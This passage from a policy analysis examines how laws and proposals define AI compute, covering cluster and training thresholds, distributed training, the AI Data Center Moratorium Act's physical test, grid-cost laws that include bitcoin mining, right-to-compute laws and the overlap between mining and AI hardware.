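A test that requires a single data centre is easy to avoid. A company could split its chips evenly between two buildings, each with a capacity of 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Neither would reach the 10²⁰ threshold, but together they would have 1.2 × 10²⁰. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, so this was already practical when President Biden signed the order.

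BIS's proposal dealt with part of the problem by dropping the single-site condition, so two buildings with a fast enough connection could have counted as one cluster. But the proposal still referred to "data center networking", and it is unclear whether that includes a fibre-optic cable between cities.

Developers can also reduce the data that sites exchange. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips updates its own copy of the model about 500 times before comparing results with the others. In the example above, if an update takes ten seconds, each site would send 280 gigabytes every 5,000 seconds, an average of 0.45 Gbit/s. Google DeepMind tested the method on models of up to 400 million parameters. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. These results are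 evidence that the method works, but not that it works equally well for the leading models, which are far larger.

A drafter could lower the network figure to catch such training, but the condition would then stop separating AI from other computing. Many homes have internet connections of 1 Gbit/s, more than twice the 0.45 Gbit/s in the example. A mining machine's network socket would still be too slow to meet the condition, but only by a factor of about four, and a manufacturer could close that gap with a slightly better part. *How to Catch a GPU* expects low-bandwidth training to make compute limits harder to maintain, partly because developers could use consumer GPUs and scattered hardware.

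It is safer to keep the network condition for each site and add a second rule for developers who use several sites to train one model. The regulator would add up only the computing that contributes to that model, as it does under a training threshold. Gamers and miners would stay outside the rule however fast their connections became. However, the regulator would have to learn about the shared training run from the developer or the data-centre operators, since counting machines would not reveal it.

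### The export rules' definition of a supercomputer

US export controls contain a cluster limit meant to cover supercomputers rather than exempt them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on parts for supercomputers in China defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁷ FLOP/s) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaFLOP/s in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres), which is enough space for roughly 400 equipment racks.

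BIS wanted to limit the simulation of weapons, so it chose the long number formats that scientists use. The definition doesn't mention AI or set a minimum network speed, though its limit on space partly substitutes for a network condition by excluding machines scattered across a country. El Capitan exceeds the 64-bit figure about 18 times over. The bitcoin mine scores zero because it does no floating-point arithmetic. The example fleet of a million gaming cards would exceed the 32-bit figure a hundredfold, but the limit on space excludes it because the cards are spread across a million homes.

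The definition also covers AI clusters, and at a much smaller size than the executive order did. An H100 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s with its ordinary circuits, so around 3,000 of them qualify. The 32-bit alternative matters for newer AI chips. Nvidia gave its GB300 systems very little 64-bit capacity, so reaching 100 petaFLOP/s would take about 72,000 of their GPUs, while about 2,400 are enough to reach 200 petaFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. As designers remove 64-bit circuits from AI chips, a limit based only on 64-bit speed would increasingly single out scientific machines. The definition does what BIS intended, but it is a poor model for a drafter who wants to regulate AI and spare science.

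### Capacity limits in proposed international agreements

Some proposed international agreements set much lower limits than the executive order. Four of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* give no numbers and concentrate on verification methods. Of the other four, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) limits only total training compute. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) also limit computing speed.

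The last column shows how long a site exactly at each proposal's speed limit, running at full speed, would take to reach the proposal's matching limit on total training compute. This time is the total limit divided by the speed limit.

| Proposal | Speed limit | Above the limit | Time to the matching training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Licence | 3.2 years to 10²⁵ FLOP |
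| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Ban | 3.2 years to 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Licence | 116 days to 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Ban | 116 days to 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s (about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) | Monitoring | 7 days to 10²² FLOP |

The same calculation gives less than 12 days for the executive order. Miotti and colleagues' limits give inspectors the most time to notice a violation, because a site just below either limit would need more than three years to break the matching training limit. However, a lower speed limit also covers more machines that have nothing to do with AI.

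In 64-bit arithmetic, the example science supercomputer is at 10 to 20 times Miotti and colleagues' licensing threshold and at or just above Aguirre's, but below both ban thresholds. In 8-bit arithmetic, El Capitan is at almost nine times Miotti and colleagues' ban threshold and slightly below Aguirre's. If an agreement applied these thresholds to all computing without specifying a number format, a national laboratory would not know whether its main simulation machine needed a licence or was illegal. The bitcoin mine scores zero under all of these limits too.

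The proposals cover less computing than their numerical limits alone suggest. Aguirre's speed limits apply to running AI models, so they do not cover weather simulations. Miotti and colleagues combine their speed limits with licences for AI developers, approval before training and identity checks on computing companies' customers. These measures are aimed at AI, but a computing centre that rents machines to both scientists and AI developers would still have to check its customers' identities. Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit on training compute excludes simulations and games for the same reason that the training thresholds in existing laws do.

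Scher and colleagues instead apply their limit to groups of AI chips, which count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have combined links of more than 25 Gbit/s or work on the same task. This excludes bitcoin mines because their machines contain no AI chips. The networking criterion alone would not exclude them, since a mine's network ports add up to far more than 25 Gbit/s. Counting capacity in units of a known AI chip also avoids some of the arguments about what counts as an operation. The US Commerce Department took a similar approach in a draft export rule that it withdrew in March 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the draft based its licensing tiers on planned computing capacity and treated shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs as relatively modest.

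Gaming hardware is harder to classify. *How to Catch a GPU* excludes consumer GPUs from its analysis and leaves open whether they could be used to break an agreement. 48 RTX 4090 cards have the same total processing performance as 16 H100s, so a large internet café could own enough to reach Scher and colleagues' limit if it included gaming cards. An agreement with a limit this low needs an explicit rule for these cards, such as counting them only when someone has connected them to work on one task.

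This limit would affect scientists most. Two standard servers hold 16 H100s, so a university department that bought a third server would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues would put the department's chips in a monitored facility, where permitted work could continue. The department would have to let inspectors verify what its chips were computing, and would have to switch off any whose use the inspectors could not confirm.

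## Identifying AI data centres by electricity and cooling

An inspector has to know which chips a site contains to apply a limit in FLOP/s or in H100s. Electricity use is easier to find out, because a developer asks the local utility for power long before any chips arrive. The building plans show the cooling system. Neither measure depends on number formats or on what counts as an operation. Many opponents of data centres also worry about their electricity use. POWER's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* reported in July 2026 that 14 states were weighing moratoriums or bans on new data centres, amid growing alarm over electricity bills.

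Several recent bills therefore define their targets by megawatts, the power supplied to a rack or the type of cooling. One bill uses these signs to identify AI, while others deliberately use electricity to group AI with bitcoin mining.

### The definition in the AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in March 2026. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres across the United States until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and several other matters. Under the bill, the buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites with the same owner or operator, are an AI data centre if they meet either of two tests:

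- The use test: someone uses the site to develop or run AI models "at scale".
- The physical test: the site's rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts, and it can either supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

The bill joins its use test and physical test with "or", so a site that meets either one is legally an AI data centre. The use test refers to AI "at scale", but the bill doesn't define that phrase or set a size for this test. The physical test sets a size but doesn't mention AI, so a large site with liquid cooling qualifies even if nobody has ever run an AI model there.

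The bill does not explain the physical test, but it evidently relies on the fact that AI chips concentrate a lot of power in a small space. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a rack with two draws up to 20.4 kilowatts. A rack of 72 newer Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts, too much for fans to cool. A litre of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air for the same rise in temperature, so engineers pipe liquid to the chips. Most racks of ordinary business servers draw less than 10 kilowatts, and air can cool them. Many such sites use chilled water to cool the air, but the bill counts liquid cooling only if the liquid reaches individual components or surrounds the hardware.

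The 20-megawatt figure is also reasonable for AI. That much power could run about 15,700 H100s, before allowing for cooling. At 40% of their top speed, they would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in under three weeks.

The physical test therefore separates AI from office computing fairly well. It does much worse with mining and science, which also pack hardware tightly. Supercomputer designers used liquid cooling long before AI developers did, and the Cray-2 of 1985 ran with its circuits submerged in a fluorocarbon liquid. Miners use it because cooler chips can run faster. Applying the definition to the example sites and a few variations gives these results:

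| Site | AI at scale? | Over 20 MW? | 20 kW racks or liquid cooling? | AI data centre? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mine, 35 MW, liquid-cooled | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bitcoin mine, 35 MW, air-cooled | No | Yes | Disputable | Disputable |
| Supercomputer running only simulations, 30 MW | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI cluster of 50,000 H100s, about 64 MW | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI site, 10 MW | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
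| Business data centre, 25 MW, 8 kW racks, air-cooled | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gaming computers in a million homes | No | No single site | Some have liquid cooling | No |

The bill refers to a site equipped to deliver 20 kilowatts to "a single server rack". The air-cooled mine's status is disputable because it depends on whether a mining shelf counts as a server rack. A standard S21 mining machine draws 3.5 kilowatts, so a shelf of six draws 21. If the shelf counts, nearly every large mine qualifies, whatever its cooling. The business data centre could also lose its exemption, because on a literal reading one dense rack among thousands would be enough to meet the threshold.

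### Real mines and supercomputers that meet the physical test

These cases are not unusual. The TOP500 list gives the power of the three American supercomputers in the next table, measured while they ran the list's benchmark. Riot Platforms, a bitcoin mining company, announced the figures for its Texas site. The figure for Colossus is the amount of power that the Tennessee Valley Authority approved in 2024.

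| Site | Main use | Power | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, California | Nuclear weapons simulation | 29.7 MW | Liquid to the components |
| Aurora, Illinois | Open science | 38.7 MW | Liquid to the components |
| Frontier, Tennessee | Open science | 24.6 MW | Liquid to the components |
| Riot's Rockdale mine, Texas | Bitcoin mining | 700 MW | Machines submerged in liquid in 200 MW of it |
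| xAI's Colossus, Tennessee | AI | 150 MW (first stage) | Liquid to the components |

All five meet the physical test. Aurora's 166 racks draw an average of 233 kilowatts each, almost twelve times the bill's figure. Raising the limit to 100 megawatts would exempt the three supercomputers but not the Rockdale mine, and would also remove smaller AI sites from the physical test.

The consequences would be serious because the bill stops construction instead of just requiring a report. A laboratory could keep running El Capitan but could not build a similar successor. Mining companies replace their machines every few years to stay competitive, but the bill does not define "upgrading", so they could not be sure that doing this was legal. The reporting duties also fit science badly. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, including a certification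 that it had used no federal, state or local subsidies, but the Energy Department owns all three supercomputers in the table, and taxpayers paid for them.

The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for use in AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. It defines an AI data centre only for the section on construction, so the term is undefined in the export section. If a court applied the construction definition to exports, an American company could not ship bitcoin mining machines to a 25-megawatt liquid-cooled mine in Canada unless Canada had passed comparable laws.

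### What removing the physical test would cost

Deleting the physical test would exempt bitcoin mines and most simulation, but it would also remove the part of the definition that works best before a site opens. The moratorium applies to construction, when a building is not yet being used to develop AI models. A court would probably read the use test to include planned use, but the government would then have to prove what the owner intended. A developer could describe a 200-megawatt hall as a general cloud facility and choose its tenants after finishing it.

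Proof would also be difficult at working sites. The landlord of a shared data centre may not know what its tenants run, and "at scale" gives a court no number to apply. The bill would let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, demand written answers and inspect sites. Those powers would help at a site already running AI, but an inspector at a site still under construction would find only the power supply and the cooling pipes, which the physical test already uses as evidence.

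Developers could also evade the physical test. A developer could install air-cooled H100 servers one to a rack, at 10.2 kilowatts each, in a building wired for no more than that per rack. The site would then meet neither the rack condition nor the cooling condition, whatever its total power. It would need twice as many racks and longer cables, and the developer would have to give up the newest chips, which come in racks of about 120 kilowatts. As with a cluster limit, the developer could also split the project between two towns. This might not work if a fibre-optic cable linked the buildings, because the bill leaves unclear whether that would make them "otherwise connected sites". The use test would still apply to both schemes, so each test covers some of the other's gaps.

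Changing "or" to "and" would be worse than deleting the physical test, because the government would have to prove both that a site was used for AI and that it met the physical conditions, and every AI site below 20 megawatts would be exempt.

A better fix is to keep the physical test but let owners rebut it, as the EU's AI Act does with its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Any site over 20 megawatts with dense racks or liquid cooling would count as an AI data centre until its owner showed otherwise. A miner could do this with purchase records for bitcoin ASICs, which have a total processing performance of zero. A laboratory would find this harder because its chips can train AI models, so it would have to show what it uses them for. The burden of proof would fall on the owner, who has the evidence, and a developer with an empty hall and no named tenants would remain covered. The drawback is that owners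 of sites not used for AI would have to file paperwork, and projects would wait while officials reviewed it.

Developers can also evade a rule by relocating, which no definition can prevent. Senator Martin Heinrich, quoted in E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*, opposes moratoriums because they push data centres to places with the lowest standards. A national moratorium would stop developers from moving between states, and Sanders's export ban is apparently meant to address moves abroad. Heinrich preferred to let companies build and make them pay for the electricity system they need, and Congress has now chosen that approach.

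### Laws that group mining with AI on purpose

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, H.R. 2347, on 3 December 2026. Section 2107 covers who pays when a large computing site connects to the grid. It applies to a "computational load site", and Altcoinlog's *Trump signs law making crypto miners pay for grid expansion* (2026) reports that the final text lists cryptocurrency mining as a qualifying use, along with AI training and other data-centre computing. Computers that only support another commercial or industrial business, such as those that run a car factory, do not count.

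Including miners makes sense here because the cost of serving a site does not depend on what it computes. A 35-megawatt mine needs the same transformers, cables and generating capacity as a 35-megawatt AI cluster connected at the same place. Under the act, utilities must charge these sites for a share of the existing transmission system and for a reasonable estimate of the extra cost of serving them. Utilities may not pass the extra retail costs on to other customers, even if the site's owner leaves early. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Grid Strategies that data centres would contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under the previous policy.

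The September draft had exempted small sites from part of these rules. According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), its retail protections applied only at 20 megawatts and above, and owners could not avoid them by building in phases or splitting the load between sites. The sponsors then extended the protections to data centres "of all sizes", according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *In Major Win For Nuclear Energy* (2026). Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* confirms that the enacted law sets no minimum consumption for the new transmission prices. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity sales, will decide which customers are eligible.

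A supercomputing centre that connects to the grid also seems to be a computational load site, since it consists mainly of computers and is not an accessory to a business. FERC could still exclude laboratories when it defines eligible customers. FERC has until early March 2027 to propose a rule.

A bitcoin miner can switch off within seconds and lose only the income from that period. If the example mine shut down for the 100 most expensive hours of the year, it would lose about 1.1% of its output. AI developers and laboratories can interrupt their work too, but their chips cost far more per megawatt, so idle time is more expensive. The act requires a lower price for any eligible customer that accepts interruptible transmission, with no special exemption for miners. Coin Insider expects bitcoin miners to benefit. This is a good way to write an exception because it depends on behaviour that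 saves the grid money rather than on the name of the industry.

An aluminium smelter that draws 100 megawatts needs new power lines as much as a data centre does, so grid costs alone can't explain why the act covers only computers. The September draft included another motive in the title "Protection of American Industry", under which it let states treat computing sites less favourably than factories. Altcoinlog reports that the final act still allows less favourable terms for computing sites.

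Other American measures use similar categories but very different sizes:

| Measure | Computing sites covered | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Cloud Act (Senate bill, 2025) | Data centres and proof-of-work mines | 100 kilowatts |
| H.R. 2347, section 2107 (law, 2026) | Sites for software, AI, mining or other data-centre computing | None for transmission prices |
| Oregon's POWER Act (law, 2025) | Data centres | 20 megawatts |
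| New York's Executive Order 62 (2026) | Data centres | 50 megawatts |
| Oklahoma's ratepayer act (law, 2026) | Data centres, mines and AI facilities | 75 megawatts |
| H.R. 9340 (passed by the House, 2026) | Sites that mainly store data or compute | 100 megawatts |

Congress.wiki's *Clean Cloud Act of 2025* describes a bill that would charge operators fees based on the emissions from their electricity. Just 29 S21 machines would exceed its limit. The example mine would fall under that bill and section 2107, but it is too small for H.R. 9340 and for the Oklahoma law summarised in KCNonline's *Ratepayer Protections Signed Into Law*. H.R. 9340, as amended in committee (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), covers customers that need electricity "primarily to operate information technology infrastructure", with no reference to AI or mining. Tom's Hardware's *House passes act to make AI data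 centers pay for grid upgrades* reports that an Oregon law raised data centres' electricity bills by 30% and lowered household power costs by 1.3%.

Senators Bill Cassidy and Cynthia Lummis group mining with AI for a different reason. Their bill, S. 4251, the *Mined in America Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is meant to help American miners replace machines made by companies related to foreign adversaries. It defines "high-density compute" as an operation or facility with high power density and intensive processing, and lists AI training, inference, blockchain validation and "advanced data processing" as examples. The definition, which sets no numerical threshold, clearly covers bitcoin mines and AI clusters, and almost certainly covers supercomputers.

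Cassidy and Lummis had good reason to write the first definition broadly, because they want to support computing sites in general and praise miners for converting facilities to AI. They wrote a second, narrow definition for the part of the bill that applies only to miners. The bill would create a voluntary certificate for mines and mining pools, which could help them qualify for federal loans and grants. From 2028, no more than 75% of a certified mine's working machines could come from manufacturers related to foreign adversaries. The limit would fall to 50% in 2029 and zero in 2030. Because these limits apply to "proof-of-work mining", they would not cover an AI cluster, however much power it used.

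A drafter can safely copy the term "high-density compute" into a law on electricity or building subsidies. In an AI safety law, the term would repeat the error in Sanders's physical test, and there would be no 20-megawatt minimum to limit the damage.

### New York's mining moratorium

New York used a narrow definition of this kind to restrict mining. In November 2022, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a two-year moratorium on certain air permits for power stations that burn fossil fuels. The state could not issue a new permit if the station supplied electricity directly to a cryptocurrency mine that used "proof-of-work authentication methods to validate blockchain transactions". It also could not renew an existing permit if the mine would use more electricity as a result. Legislators worried that miners would revive old power stations, as the company Greenidge had done on Seneca Lake, where a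 former coal plant now burned gas to mine bitcoin. The moratorium did not cover Greenidge's application to renew its permit, because the company had filed it before the law passed.

The law spared other users without a threshold for computing power or electricity. AI training, simulation and games fell outside it at any size because they involve no proof of work. So did cryptocurrencies that choose validators by the coins they put up as collateral, including Ethereum, the second-largest, which had switched to that method two months earlier. The definition is also fairly easy to check, since a mine has to send its results to a pool or to the bitcoin network to earn anything.

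The law's precise definition of mining spared AI completely, but it made the law under-inclusive as a climate measure. If an AI company had leased the same power station and run it just as hard, the emissions would have been the same and the moratorium would not have applied. A mine that bought its electricity from the grid was also exempt, even if that electricity came from gas. Section 2107 of the federal act has nearly the opposite coverage, because it applies only to sites connected to the grid and so leaves out a mine that runs entirely on its own power station. Each condition suits its law's purpose, since a site off the grid imposes no grid costs but can still pollute the air.

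The moratorium expired in November 2024. In July 2026, Hochul turned to data centres with Executive Order 62, which directs state agencies to hold back permits for those of 50 megawatts or more while the state studies their environmental effects.

### The "right to compute"

Some state legislators have responded to such restrictions by protecting computing in general. Montana was the first state to pass a "right to compute" law, SB 212, in April 2025. It covers "computational resources", which include any hardware, software or infrastructure that processes or stores information. Any government restriction on owning or using these for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that discriminate by race or restrict speech because of its content, and governments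 usually fail it.

The law lists some interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances that data centres cause, such as noise. It also requires companies that let AI control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, to write a risk management policy.

Senator Daniel Zolnikov, who sponsored the bill, and other supporters regard computers as tools for speech and as private property, so they want the government to justify a restriction before imposing it. They also hope that legal certainty will attract investment. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, adopted a version of the law, and legislators in Ohio and New Hampshire introduced similar proposals in 2025.

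Critics object that the strictest test in American law is wrong for a technology whose dangers are still uncertain, because a state that wanted to act before an accident would have little evidence to show a court. They also argue that the main beneficiaries are companies with large data centres, since nobody was trying to take away people's laptops. Supporters can answer that Montana's list of compelling interests leaves room to act against known harms, but the list is less helpful for AI risks nobody has yet observed.

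A right-to-compute law like Montana's protects bitcoin miners, laboratories and gamers as well as AI developers, so a state threshold that covers too much gives those wrongly included a reason to sue. Suppose Montana's environmental agency cited the risks of advanced AI to refuse permits to every site over 20 megawatts with liquid cooling. A bitcoin miner would have a strong case that the rule was not narrowly tailored, because mining hardware cannot train an AI model. A rule limited to training AI models above 10²⁶ operations would be easier to defend, though an AI developer could still sue and demand proof that the limit was necessary.

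The law also affects electricity rules less than its name suggests. Charging a site the real cost of a new power line probably does not restrict anyone's use of a computer. A separate Montana law, SB 178 of 2023, also sponsored by Zolnikov, bars discriminatory electricity rates for cryptocurrency miners. The new federal act allows states to charge computing sites more than it costs to serve them, but Montana's regulators may be unable to charge miners this way unless the legislature changes SB 178.

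A later legislature can amend or repeal both Montana laws because they are ordinary statutes. Neither law can override an act of Congress, so Sanders's moratorium would apply in Montana if it passed. The New Hampshire proposal would have amended the state constitution, which binds the legislature as well, but it could not have overridden federal law either.

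## Exempting mining when it shares hardware with AI

A rule that counts integer operations or a site's megawatts needs an exemption for bitcoin mining. Regulators can exempt bitcoin ASICs without missing any AI computing, because these chips have no multiplication circuits and cannot train a model. They also score zero under the US export rules.

The exemption should cover the chip rather than the whole machine, because someone could put AI chips inside a mining machine's case. It also shouldn't be limited to chips for SHA-256, bitcoin's hash function. Dashjr's *Draft BIP* describes a 2026 split in which a minority of bitcoin users switched to another hash function, BLAKE2b, and chips built for that would be just as useless for AI. Exempting only chips without multiplication circuits would also be too strict. The hash function of Kaspa, a smaller cryptocurrency, includes a multiplication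 by a small matrix (a grid of numbers), so Kaspa ASICs need circuits for it. But nobody can use those circuits for AI, because the blockchain determines the matrix and the chip immediately scrambles the result. The exemption should instead depend on whether owners can give the chip their own numbers to multiply and read the answer.

### Graphics cards and Ethereum

Owners of graphics cards can use them for both mining and AI. Until September 2022, the largest group of miners using these cards mined Ethereum. Its hash function repeatedly read from a data file of several gigabytes, so memory speed limited it more than arithmetic did. Chips built specifically for mining (ASICs) therefore had only a modest advantage, and most miners used the same cards as gamers and many AI researchers.

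Ethereum's miners were computing roughly 900 trillion hashes per second in the network's last weeks of proof of work. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) gives the speed of an RTX 3080 Ti as 112 million hashes per second, so the miners' combined speed was equivalent to that of about 8 million of those cards. When Ethereum stopped using proof of work on 15 September 2022, this hardware immediately lost its main use. According to the Congressional Research Service, some miners shut down and others moved to smaller cryptocurrencies. A regulator who had exempted the cards because they mined Ethereum would then have had to find out how millions of them were being used.

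The slow connections in many mining machines limit this risk. Miners often connect each card to the computer through a cheap adapter that carries about one gigabyte per second, compared with 600 between A100s in a server. Training a large model across such cards would be very slow unless the owner rebuilt the machines. But a small model fits on one card, and running it there requires only different software.

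### Nvidia's licence and hash-rate limiter

Nvidia has twice tried to separate the uses of its gaming cards, for commercial reasons. It first tried around the start of 2018, by adding a clause to the licence for the software that its GeForce and Titan cards need. The *License For Customer Use of NVIDIA GeForce Software* bars use in data centres, "except that blockchain processing in a datacenter is permitted". The Register (2018) pointed out that this affected organisations that used the cards for machine learning, simulation and data analysis. Nvidia said it had not designed the cards for data centres, but Data Center Dynamics reported that many people saw the clause as a way to sell the more expensive Tesla chips.

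The clause's exemption for mining had two weaknesses that a law could easily repeat. It defined neither "datacenter" nor "blockchain processing". It also depended entirely on use, so a hall of 10,000 GeForce cards complied while the cards mined but broke the licence once they trained a model. The licence did not require customers to show which they were doing. Nvidia's *Driver License Agreement* of February 2025 keeps the ban on data centres but no longer has the blockchain exception, and it requires customers to provide information that Nvidia reasonably requests to verify compliance.

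In its second attempt, Nvidia built a mining limit into the product. Miners were buying so many cards that gamers couldn't get them, so in February 2021 Nvidia announced that the RTX 3060's software would detect signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) also announced a separate line of mining processors without display outputs, which gamers would not want. Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti* reported that Nvidia then extended the limit to newly made cards of those three models. Nvidia's software stopped applying the limit in October 2022, a month after Ethereum switched away from mining.

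The limiter was designed to detect one hash function. A regulator that exempts mining has the harder task of recognising mining in general, including methods nobody has invented yet, and one recent method uses the same arithmetic as AI.

### Proof of work from matrix multiplication

Bitcoin's hashes have no use outside bitcoin, and computer scientists have long looked for a proof of work with useful results. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) proposes one based on multiplying matrices, which it estimates makes up at least half, and often 70–80%, of the computing in neural network training.

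The miner chooses two matrices, A and B. In an AI model, A could hold the data entering one layer and B that layer's parameters. The miner then follows four steps:

1. Hash A and B together with a fresh number from the blockchain. The result determines two "noise" matrices, E and F, which nobody could have predicted.
2. Add the noise and multiply the results, (A + E) × (B + F), one small block at a time.
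3. Hash the intermediate results of that multiplication. If a hash falls below the target, the miner has a valid proof of work.
4. Subtract the effect of the noise to recover the product that the AI model needs:

A × B = (A + E) × (B + F) − A × F − E × (B + F)

Without noise, a miner could choose matrices full of zeros and skip the work. But with completely random noise, step 4 would take as much computation as two more full multiplications, tripling the computation needed for each useful result. Komargodski and colleagues therefore build each noise matrix by multiplying a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one. Removing this noise takes little computation, but a miner who chose zeros could also produce the final product without doing the full multiplication. The proof therefore uses the intermediate results, which seem to require the full calculation. This is a conjecture, and the scheme's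 security depends on it.

The claimed overhead is "1+o(1)", meaning that the extra work becomes a negligible fraction of the total as the matrices grow. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ steps. Creating and removing the noise takes six smaller multiplications, which use thin matrices r numbers wide and take n² × r steps each, so the extra fraction is 6r ÷ n. If r is 128, this is 19% for matrices of 4,096 rows and 1.9% for matrices of 40,000, a size that Komargodski and colleagues say large language models reach. Hashing adds a little more. Komargodski and Weinstein (2026) call the benefit "2-for-1" in the published version, because a GPU's owner would get both an AI result and a chance of new coins.

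### Pearl, a network that uses the method

A cryptocurrency called Pearl has used this method since 27 April 2026. Philpot (2026) calls it the first to use AI-related proof of work in production at any real scale. Tom's Hardware reported a short-lived rush to mine it, in which one RTX 5090 could earn about $34 a day before returns fell.

*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) estimated that by June the network was as fast as about 320,000 RTX 3090 cards and drew 112 megawatts. An RTX 3090 can perform at most about 284 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second. At top speed, 320,000 of them would perform about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ in about 13 days.

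Almost none of this computing seems to serve AI. Pearl accepts any matrices of whole numbers between −64 and 64, and its developers' reference mining code fills them with random numbers. Basu examined 8,012 machines in a pool with about a fifth of the network's speed and concluded that all of them could have run AI models. But the most widely used mining program contained no recognisable trace of AI software. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, as Basu acknowledges, and the rest of the network could differ. Miners also have a financial reason to use random matrices, because running an AI model at the same time would, by Basu's estimate, reduce their mining speed by 10–30%.

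Pearl computes with short whole numbers, which suit running a finished model better than training one, because most training still uses floating-point numbers. A developer therefore can't yet pass off a leading training run as Pearl mining. But the same calculation can already both run a model and mine Pearl, so a law that treats "AI" and "mining" as separate categories would put it in both.

The effect of a broad definition of mining depends on whether the law restricts miners or exempts them. New York's expired moratorium covered power stations that supplied mines using proof of work to validate transactions. That wording would have included an AI company that mined Pearl as a by-product. An exemption in the same words would free that company from an AI rule, and mining would add only a few per cent of overhead while earning it some coins. A bitcoin mine can show what it does by producing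 the hashes it sent to its pool, but a Pearl miner's accepted proofs show only that someone multiplied matrices and don't show where the numbers came from.

Pearl also shows how easily GPU owners can switch between AI and mining. Basu describes a miner who moved five RTX 5090 cards from an AI rental service to Pearl and reported earning $220 a day. When the mining program became public in May, the share of cheaper GPUs in use on one rental site rose from 57% to 94%, and their prices rose by 38%. Basu attributes only part of the price rise to Pearl. If mining becomes less profitable than renting to AI users, owners can switch the same cards back.

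### Mining companies that host AI

Owners of bitcoin ASICs can't switch their machines to AI, but they can replace them. A mining company already has land and a large grid connection, which AI companies may wait years to get. Cacciatore, in *AI Markets*, describes a 15-year agreement that gives the AI cloud company CoreWeave 600 megawatts at Galaxy Digital's site in Texas, a former mine. The average American data centre uses about 40. Several other mining companies have announced the value of their contracts:

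| Mining company and customer | Announced | Power | Length | Value | Value per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, CoreWeave | October 2024 | 500 MW | 12 years | $8.7 billion | $1.5 million |
| TeraWulf, Fluidstack | August 2025 | 200 MW | 10 years | $3.7 billion | $1.9 million |
| Cipher Mining, Amazon Web Services | November 2025 | 300 MW | 15 years | $5.5 billion | $1.2 million |
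| IREN, Microsoft | November 2025 | 200 MW | 5 years | $9.7 billion | $9.7 million, including chips |

Mining earns much less. A megawatt runs about 286 S21 machines. The Congressional Research Service puts the reward for each block at 3.125 bitcoins and the price of a bitcoin in early March 2026 at about $71,000. If the whole network computes 1,000 quintillion hashes per second, those machines earn about $670,000 a year, excluding transaction fees. The miner pays $440,000 of that for electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour, whereas AI tenants usually pay for their electricity separately.

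Conversion is expensive, however. TeraWulf estimated $8–10 million per megawatt for its Fluidstack buildings, whereas a mining hall typically costs less than $1 million per megawatt, excluding the machines. IREN agreed to pay Dell about $5.8 billion, or $29 million per megawatt, for the chips and related equipment for its Microsoft contract. Cacciatore expects only a small share of mining companies to manage the conversion, because AI also needs denser power, better cooling and faster networks.

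As these costs show, a company that converts a mine keeps the site and the power lines but replaces the machines and most of the building. Suppose a regulator exempts the site of the 35-megawatt example mine, and the owner later fills it with H100s. The regulator's register would still list the site as a mine. The same power could run about 27,000 H100s, before allowing for cooling, and they could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in under 11 days.

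An exemption for mining companies would go out of date in the same way. CoreWeave began in 2017 as an Ethereum mining company called Atlantic Crypto. Bitdeer's *Form 20-F* for 2025 describes a company that mines bitcoin, makes mining machines and sells AI cloud services, and lists delays in converting "mining datacenters to AI datacenters" among its business risks. Exempting Bitdeer as a miner would also exempt its AI cloud. If the law exempted only companies that do nothing but mine, Bitdeer would lose the exemption for its ASICs, even though they are as harmless as any other company's.

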